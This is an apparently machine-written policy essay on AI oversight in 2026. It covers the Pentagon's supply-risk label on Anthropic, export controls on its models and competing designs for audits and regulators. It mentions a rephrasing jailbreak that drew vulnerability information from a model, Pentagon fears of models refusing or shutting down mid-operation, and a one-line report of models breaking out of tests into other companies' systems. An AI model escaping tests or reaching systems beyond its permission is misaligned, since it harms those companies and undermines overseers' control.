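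The department did have a security argument. Michael warned in his memo that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that an Anthropic executive had also questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, which made Michael doubt that the software would keep working. Writing for a think tank allied with the administration, Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier of critical AI should not keep control over lawful military uses.

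I think this worry deserves some sympathy, because the Pentagon is also a customer and can't fully check what a model will refuse to do in untested situations.

But Anthropic showed in court that it cannot see, alter or shut down a model once it is running on the Pentagon's systems, and that the Pentagon tests each new version before using it. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hidden. Its remaining reason was that it did not trust Anthropic, partly because of the company's public criticism.

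Because Hegseth had used two laws, two courts heard the dispute:

- On 26 March Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked the measures before her, including the designation under one of the laws.
- In April the federal appeals court in Washington refused to pause the designation under the other law. As MeriTalk reported, it weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military purchasing during a conflict.
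- At a hearing in May, one appeals judge called AI "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.
- On 27 August Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech. CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic* reported that she permanently barred officials from enforcing the measures.
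- On 25 September the appeals court upheld the designation under the second law by two votes to one.
- On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected them to agree.

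The courts reached different results partly because they applied different laws. The law Lin applied concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage a system. The appeals court read the law in its case to cover anybody who might manipulate a product so that it stops working, even with good intentions. The courts also disagreed about the government's motive. Lin concluded that the government was reacting to Anthropic's public statements, while the appeals court concluded that it was reacting to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations.

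A hospital would learn almost nothing from this label about whether Claude is safe for patients' records. The government itself didn't consistently treat Anthropic as dangerous, because officials were discussing how to use its new Mythos model within weeks. Lin accepted that the Pentagon could simply have bought from another company.

The designation also punished Anthropic for keeping a restriction it had written into its terms. The dissenting appeals judge, Karen Henderson, warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice between accepting the secretary's demands and becoming a "national security threat". A developer that expects this will be more reluctant to promise customers that it will never allow a particular use. But anyone who cares about Anthropic's two restrictions now has better reason to trust them, because the company kept them even though doing so hurt it considerably.

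### Nineteen days without two models

On 2 June Trump signed an executive order asking developers to give the government access to powerful new models up to 30 days before release. Compliance was voluntary, and the order was mainly a response to cybersecurity risks. Ten days later the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic took both offline for everyone, presumably because it could not reliably check each user's nationality.

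*Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) relayed reports that Amazon had prompted the decision. Amazon's researchers found they could get Fable to reveal information about software vulnerabilities by rephrasing a question. According to The Next Web, Amazon's chief executive took the concern to the Treasury secretary. The security worry is understandable because a foreign attacker could use the same trick. But Amazon owns part of Anthropic and also sells competing models, so its motives are open to question.

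Anthropic called the flaw minor and said rival models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, would give the same information without any trick. Dozens of security executives signed a letter calling the ability normal for any model that can write secure code. One of them, Chris Wysopal, pointed out that companies use these models to find flaws in their own software, so taking them offline also hurts defenders. He complained that there was "nothing open and public" about how the government was deciding.

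Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* reported that industry and government had no agreed measure of how serious a "jailbreak" (a way around a model's safeguards) must be to cause alarm. A person familiar with the dispute thought such a measure might have prevented the export controls. The natural place to develop one would be a federal centre that had a budget of $15 million, though a think tank estimated it needed $84 million.

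In late June the administration also pressed OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 government-approved partners. No American company had previously launched a frontier model under a government-managed access list. On 26 June officials let Anthropic share Mythos with more than 100 approved companies but kept Fable blocked without explaining why. Both models returned on 1 July, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 widely that month.

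OpenAI's Sam Altman called the negotiations "a very productive process", though a company that needs the government's goodwill for its next launch has reason to praise them. The government had examined the model but took no responsibility for the result. The White House said it had neither approved nor disapproved the release, so customers couldn't treat the release as government certification of the model.

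These interventions can cost a company far more than the state laws' fines. If the two Anthropic models had accounted for a tenth of its sales at its later third-quarter pace, 19 days without them would have cost about $350 million, more than 100 times the largest fine for a single violation in Illinois. The actual loss was probably smaller, because customers could switch to Anthropic's older models. A penalty that large could deter much bad behaviour if companies knew which behaviour would trigger it.

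### What did customers do?

Federal agencies reacted fastest because the president had ordered them to. Within days of his February post, the Treasury, the State Department and the health department had begun to drop Claude. Roytburg reported that by mid-June the Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models and would no longer depend on a single provider. This is the clearest case of a customer spreading its purchases across several suppliers, but it is unusual because the Pentagon caused the disruption itself.

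Contractors had to guess what the rules were. TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), which three other technology associations joined, described terminated contracts and frozen partnerships to the appeals court. According to the brief, members had spent time and money "parsing the meaning of social media posts". Hegseth had posted that contractors could do no business with Anthropic. The Justice Department later told Lin's court that they could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, and even as a general tool for writing military software (Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*). In the meantime, a cautious contractor might have dropped Claude unnecessarily.

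The damage spread beyond defence. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recorded that one partner with a multimillion-dollar Anthropic contract switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they had doubts about being associated with it. These facts come from Anthropic's evidence, but the government did not dispute them.

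Customers may inquire without cancelling, however, and the broader payment data show no sign that they left in large numbers. Anthropic made a record gain among Ramp's customers in March and gained again between April and July, a period that includes the export controls. But Ramp's figures can't show whether a customer that kept paying Anthropic also signed up a second supplier as a backup. Anthropic has said the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business, which is compatible with fast growth if it would otherwise have grown even faster.

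Foreign buyers had the most reason to worry in June, because the export controls singled them out by nationality. A bank in Frankfurt could have done everything right and still lost access because of a dispute in Washington. But there is very little evidence of how such buyers reacted. David Linthicum, a cloud computing analyst, offered Roytburg only a prediction that foreign customers might drift towards suppliers in their own countries, though he thought Europe had no real alternative.

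Nobody has published how many customers lost access to Fable or Mythos, which models they used instead, or how many came back. Anthropic warned investors about delayed purchases, but that warning can't replace those figures. A survey of European and Asian buyers before and after June would have been especially useful.

### Why executives asked for a framework

Saif Khan, a former Biden administration official, called the American approach "opaque, almost vibes-based". That is more accurate than an unnamed senior AI executive's description of the new system as "a de facto European-style licensing regime", because in Europe a developer can look up the thresholds, duties and fines in a published law. Dean Ball, who had worked for the Trump administration and was about to join OpenAI, thought the government's concerns were entirely legitimate but that it was probably overreacting.

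The Next Web reported that the industry was preparing a coordinated push for a formal framework, through an executive order or legislation. Companies were also afraid to press too hard in case the government retaliated with more export controls. This fear is a good reason to want written rules, since a company can then object to a decision without worrying about retaliation.

A developer might prefer a longer review if it were more predictable. Suppose nine out of ten reviews take two days and the tenth takes 60. The average is about eight days, but the developer can't promise customers a launch date. If every review took 30 days, the developer could plan for it, and so could a bank that wanted to switch to the new model on 1 September.

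This is mainly a demand for predictability, since the executives wanted to know what the government would ask for and how long it would take. Credibility would also require that customers could see what the reviewers found and that companies faced a real penalty for breaking their promises. The CCIA joined the court brief against the Pentagon in April and then asked the governor of Illinois to veto compulsory audits. Those positions are consistent for a group that wants to limit government interference, but not for one that mainly wants to make safety promises believable.

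A framework can also give companies predictability without informing their customers. The June order set a deadline of 1 August for the voluntary framework. In November, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) that officials would not release information about it. Even if developers know exactly what the tests involve, the tests can't do much to reassure a hospital that can't read their standards.

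### A "morally binding" accord

On 29 September Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the president's preferred term for AI. The signers were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models should have:

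1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, including in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. They should also stop models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

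The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. The accord creates no legal duties, though it mentions that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reported that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility".

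The four layers are sensible, and the third resembles the Illinois audit. Google and Meta belong to the trade group that had asked for a veto of that audit a few months earlier, so they may have objected more to being compelled than to outside auditors. They may also have changed their minds after several developers' models broke out of tests and into other companies' systems over the summer. But a signer that hires a lenient auditor, or none, faces no fine. The voluntary White House commitments of 2023 had the same weakness.

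The accord could still have some force, because a company that broke a promise made personally to the president might fear export controls or the loss of federal contracts. But if the government blocked a model, customers couldn't easily tell whether the developer had skipped its audit or offended an official.

### Can a federal regulator be independent?

Congress has often tried to protect regulators from politics by giving their leaders fixed terms and limiting the president's power to dismiss them. In March 2025 Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the Federal Trade Commission, without accusing her of wrongdoing. The law allowed removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and the Supreme Court had upheld that protection in 1935. But in September 2025 the Court let the dismissal take effect while it considered her case, *Trump v. Slaughter*.

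If a president can dismiss commissioners over policy, Congress can't make an AI regulator independent merely by giving its leaders fixed terms. Commissioners would know that approving a model from a company the president disliked could get them fired. There is a serious democratic case for presidential control, since voters can remove a president but not a commissioner. But a bank signing a five-year contract wants the standard behind a certificate to stay in place after the next election.

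The case would have made no difference to the events of June, because presidents have always been able to fire the commerce secretary. It matters more for a future federal AI agency. Published criteria and court review could still restrain such an agency, but courts can be slow. In the Pentagon litigation, Anthropic waited almost seven months for the appeals court's decision.

The president can't dismiss state regulators such as the Illinois attorney general, whom voters elect, or the officials who will run New York's AI office. These regulators have political interests too, but they might still give a fair hearing to a developer that has fallen out with the federal government. If Congress overrides the state laws and gives the regulators' work to a federal department, customers will lose that protection.

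## Which designs earn trust without protecting incumbents?

A hospital that reads an audit of an AI supplier has to trust the people who wrote the standard and the people who did the checking. It also has to hope that the published version leaves out nothing important. A small supplier may worry more about the bill. Five proposals for overseeing AI companies handle these concerns differently:

| Proposal | Who writes the standard | Who picks and pays the checker | What a customer sees | Cost to a small supplier |
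|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent standards board with outside auditors | Full-time experts without ties to the companies | The audited company, if AI follows accounting | The standard and the auditor's opinion | High if the standard copies how large companies organize themselves |
| Industry-funded regulator under government supervision | The regulator's board | The regulator does the checking, and companies pay it fees | Undecided | Low while it covers only frontier developers |
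| Competing private regulators with government licences | Government sets the required results, and each regulator chooses its methods | The company | The required results, and which regulator the company uses | Lower if competition makes checks cheaper |
| State-approved verification bodies, as in California | The bodies propose methods, and a state agency decides which bodies qualify | The company | A company's results only if it shares them | Nothing, unless customers demand an audit |
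| Graded audits | Whoever adopts the grades | Usually the company | How thorough the audit was, and what it found | Depends on the grade customers ask for |

### An accountants' club that became a board

In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026), a law professor at Berkeley, wrote that AI companies already have internal safety procedures but that "nobody independent checks that the process happened". He wants a written safety standard and outside auditors who verify that each developer follows it, a system modeled on accounting.

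In 1973 professional accounting bodies set up a committee in London to write international accounting standards. For about 25 years it was, as Gadinis put it, "a club". The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) refused to recognize the committee's rules unless the committee changed. In 2001 a new board replaced it. The board's members worked full-time, gave up their ties to accounting firms and drew salaries from a foundation they did not control. In 2009 public authorities, including the SEC and the European Commission, formed a monitoring board to oversee the foundation. The monitoring board approves the foundation's trustees, who choose the standard-setters, but it can't veto an accounting rule.

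More than 140 jurisdictions now require these standards. AB magazine reported that the board's new chair and the next chair of its trustees are both former financial regulators. The United States has its own board with a similar design. Listed companies must pay a fee to fund it, so none of them can punish it by withholding money.

The accountants gave up control of their standard-setting body because companies wanted access to American investors, and the SEC controlled that access. Large buyers of AI could apply similar pressure. Government purchasing offices, for instance, could refuse to accept a standard that developers had written for one another. The companies that signed September's White House accord agreed to meet and develop safety standards, which is much closer to the accountants' 1973 arrangement than to their 2001 one.

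Gadinis prefers a private board because a federal AI agency would answer to the president. He wrote that every federal agency except the Federal Reserve does so since the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter* in June 2026. But a private board can face political pressure too. In October 2008, during the financial crisis, European officials threatened to override one of the international board's rules. Within days, the board skipped its usual public consultation and changed the rule so that banks could avoid reporting some of their losses. The new rule was at least public, unlike a private conversation between a developer and an official.

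Large companies could also gain an advantage if the board started from their existing procedures, as Gadinis suggests. He praises Microsoft's system, which includes a committee of senior executives, a central office, and staff in every engineering team, and has reviewed more than 1,900 sensitive uses of AI since 2019. A startup with 15 employees could not copy that system. The board could avoid this problem by setting a requirement, such as having someone outside the project review each sensitive use, and letting each company decide how to meet it.

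The reform of 2001 also left companies free to choose their own auditors. Enron collapsed that year, and Congress responded by creating a separate body to inspect the auditors of listed companies. An AI standards board would need a similar body, or a rule like the one in the Gujarat trial that keeps auditors from depending on the companies they check. For now, the board is only a proposal in an opinion article.

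### A FINRA for AI

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that regulates American brokerage firms. The firms pay for it through fees, it can fine or expel them, and the SEC supervises it. On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a similar body for frontier AI.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* describes a body that would test AI models for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and deception. Developers would submit a model up to 30 days before release. Taking part would be voluntary at first and later required for releasing a model in the United States.

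Treasury secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a government version. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a Bloomberg report, said that it would answer to the SEC and that the White House chief of staff was reviewing it. Nobody had decided how to fund it. In mid-September Gadinis still described it as something the Treasury wanted, but said it would answer to a Treasury official.

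The Treasury's plan would let Wall Street firms help set the standards alongside AI companies. Banks buy a lot of AI, so they would have a good reason to insist on tests that matter to customers. But they mostly worry about cyberattacks, and a small clinic that worries about wrong doses would have no one to represent it.

The Council on Foreign Relations compared industry funding to the way credit ratings worked before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies that sold bonds paid the agencies that rated them. The comparison is only partly fair. A bond seller that disliked one agency's rating could take its business to another, but a single AI regulator with compulsory fees wouldn't lose income by being strict. Companies would have to influence it in other ways, such as through its board.

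FINRA's own history shows how that can happen. In 1996 the SEC found that FINRA's predecessor had failed to investigate some rule-breaking properly and that securities dealers had too much influence over it. The SEC made it give the public and other outsiders more say, and public members now outnumber industry members on FINRA's board. On 2 November 2026 FINRA asked the SEC to let industry members outnumber public ones by one or two instead, according to Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026).

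FINRA argues that circumstances have changed because its predecessor sold the Nasdaq stock market in 2006 and professional staff now control enforcement decisions. That may be right, but FINRA's public majority may not last, which matters to anyone copying FINRA because of it.

The Council on Foreign Relations proposed that AI companies pay for shared testing equipment, while only other sources fund the people who set safety standards. This would reduce the companies' influence over the standards, as long as the people setting them didn't also depend on the companies for expertise.

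Customers might see very little of what an AI regulator finds. FINRA runs a free public database where investors can look up a broker's disciplinary record. An AI regulator could publish a similar record, but a detailed report on how well a model designs weapons might be classified. A hospital could then find out that a model passed a test but not what the test involved.

Political control is hard to avoid here as well. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that FINRA probably can't expel a firm before the SEC has a chance to review the decision. Kevin Frazier, of the University of Texas, has written a paper on whether a FINRA for AI would be constitutional (Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026)). Government supervision would help such a body survive in court, but it would also place the body under officials whom the president can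 dismiss. Congress could limit the damage by requiring those officials to publish their reasons whenever they overrule the body's decision on a model.

*Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...* (Steele, 2026) argues that self-regulatory bodies can play a narrow role in AI but can't replace public oversight. Running tests seems narrow enough to leave to these bodies, but the companies that profit from a risk shouldn't decide how much of it the public should bear.

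### Private regulators that compete for clients

*Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), by Jack Clark (later a co-founder of Anthropic) and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, proposes dividing regulation between the government and private regulators. The government decides what results it wants, for example that AI software makes a serious error in fewer than 1% of doctors' notes. It licenses several of these regulators, and each AI company must buy the services of one. One regulator might monitor the software continuously, while another sends doctors to inspect samples.

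Competition among regulators could help small suppliers. If one regulator offered startups a simple service for $30,000, other regulators would have to match the offer or lose those customers. A government agency with no competitors has less reason to make its procedures cheap.

The danger is that regulators will compete by being lenient. Clark and Hadfield wrote that regulators would not compete on quality, meaning how well they achieve the government's goals, but that holds only if the government enforces it. Suppose a regulator could attract 20 more clients by being lenient, and would earn $20,000 a year from each. If the government had a 10% chance each year of noticing, losing the licence would have to cost the regulator at least $4 million to deter it. A small regulator probably isn't worth that much. If more frequent checks raised the chance to 50%, a loss of $800,000 would be enough.

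The government can do this for errors in doctors' notes, because hospitals produce thousands of notes a day and somebody can count the mistakes. It can't do this for a catastrophe that has never happened, because a strict regulator and a lenient one would have equally clean records until the disaster. Regulatory markets therefore seem much better suited to ordinary AI products than to the severe risks that frontier laws address. Hadfield and Clark acknowledged in a later paper, *Regulatory Markets* (2023), that the approach won't work in all circumstances.

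Two members of Congress released a similar proposal in June 2026, the draft Great American AI Act, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes in *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). Under the draft, a federal centre would license private verification organizations and could suspend them. Large frontier developers would have to hire one of these organizations twice a year to audit them. The centre would also review the audit results, which would make it easier to spot a lenient organization.

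### Legal protection in exchange for an audit

California's SB 813, the voluntary audit law of September 2026, was originally far more generous to AI companies. Under the March 2025 version, the attorney general would have approved private bodies to certify AI products. If a certified product injured somebody, the victim could not have won damages from any company involved unless the misconduct was intentional.

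The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) gave the example of a company that notices serious safety problems in its certified self-driving cars but sends them out anyway. If a car killed a pedestrian, the family could not have held either the company or the software's developer responsible. Fathom, the organization that sponsored the bill, hoped to become a certifier itself.

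Protection like this can make a product less safe. Suppose a supplier has a 2% chance each year of a $10 million claim, which costs it $200,000 a year on average. Spending $80,000 on extra monitoring would halve the risk and save $100,000, so the supplier does it. But if a $50,000 certificate removes the liability completely, the supplier buys that, and the monitoring no longer saves it any money. A strict certifier could require the monitoring, but the committee warned of a "race to the bottom" among certifiers competing for business.

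Supporters replied that AI changes too fast for ordinary agencies, and that clear legal rules would encourage people to adopt it. A careful developer also has some reason to want protection, because a court might find it negligent even if it followed the best methods available. And few companies might volunteer for an audit without a reward.

The committee suggested that the trust of customers and government purchasers might be enough reward for companies that volunteer for audits. If customers pay more for audited AI, companies should volunteer even without legal protection.

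Legislators reduced the protection in stages. In April 2025 the bill's author agreed that certification would only create a presumption that the developer had been careful, which a victim could overturn with evidence. The final law only lets a court consider the audit. The Consumer Attorneys of California had opposed the original bill and argued that courts could already take good safety standards into account.

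Under the law, a verification body may charge the companies it assesses normal market rates, as long as its fee doesn't depend on the result (GovBuddy). The body must send the state a yearly summary of its methods, but the law doesn't require it to publish its findings about any company. The working groups that help write the criteria must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. This should stop one company from writing the rules alone, though competitors can still agree on a rule that suits them all.

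Xinhua reported that the Business Software Alliance opposed the law, partly because it could add another set of standards to those emerging elsewhere. By July, Ohio had a bill for similar verification bodies and Connecticut had a plan for a pilot programme.

### Grading the audit

A customer can easily mistake a quick audit for a thorough one. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" to show the difference. At the lowest level, auditors examine particular AI systems for a limited time. At the highest, they check the company continuously, with methods meant to work even if the company tries to deceive them. The two types of SOC 2 report are a simpler version of the same idea.

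The level describes the audit, not the safety of the company. Suppose a brief audit finds no faults in one developer, while a much deeper audit finds two faults in another. The second developer may look worse, but a hospital knows far more about it and can ask whether it has fixed the faults.

Graded audits could still protect large companies if buyers routinely demanded the highest level from everyone, because a developer with thousands of employees can host auditors all year and a startup can't. The audit level should match the harm a product could do, so that a company selling note-writing software doesn't need the same scrutiny as one whose model might help somebody build a weapon.

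The grades also don't determine who pays the auditor. Brundage and colleagues discuss alternatives to having the audited company pay, but a lenient auditor could give a high grade as easily as a clean report. No state has made the levels compulsory, though an Illinois auditor could use them voluntarily, because the state's law already requires auditors to explain their methods.

### Two suppliers and one hospital

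Suppose a hospital has offers from two suppliers of software that writes up doctors' notes, each charging $100,000 a year. The large supplier has 2,000 such contracts and trains its own model. The small one has 20 and rents its model from the large one. All the costs that follow are invented.

Under an independent standards board, both suppliers must test every update, keep a record of errors and show it to an outside auditor. The small supplier spends $120,000, half on the audit and half on staff time. The large one spends $1 million because it has many more teams and records to examine.

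Under competing regulators, the government requires that fewer than 1% of notes contain a serious error. Before each of the year's four updates, the regulator runs the new version on 1,000 recorded appointments, and doctors check the notes. An update fails if it makes more than four serious errors. Software with a true error rate of 1% would pass only about 3% of the time, while software with a rate of 0.2% would pass about 95% of the time. At $15 a note, the four tests cost $60,000, and the regulator charges another $20,000. The large supplier pays the same, because it doesn't need a bigger sample.

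| | Standards board | Competing regulators |
|---|---|---|
| Small supplier's cost per contract | $6,000 | $4,000 |
| Large supplier's cost per contract | $500 | $40 |
| Small supplier's disadvantage per contract | $5,500 | $3,960 |
| What the hospital learns | Whether each supplier tests its software and records its errors | Whether the software meets the 1% limit |
| What it still doesn't know | How often the software is wrong | Whether the supplier protects patients' data |

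The hospital would probably find the regulators' result more useful, and in this example the small supplier also pays less for it. But AI software changes often. If both suppliers updated their software every month, the tests would cost each supplier $200,000 a year, and the small supplier's disadvantage would grow to $9,900 per contract.

A common fund would largely solve this problem. If both suppliers paid into it in proportion to their revenue, the original four tests would cost each of them about $79 per contract. The fund could also choose the checkers, so neither supplier could shop for a lenient one. The large supplier could fairly object that it was paying for its competitor's tests. A supplier with poor software might also keep asking for new tests, but charging each supplier for its own repeat tests would discourage that.

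The small supplier would still depend on a competitor for evidence about the model it rents. The hospital will want to know how secure that model is, but the large supplier has little reason to share its audit report quickly when doing so would help a rival win the contract. Any of these designs could include a rule that a developer must give the companies that rent its model the same report it gives its own customers, at the same time.
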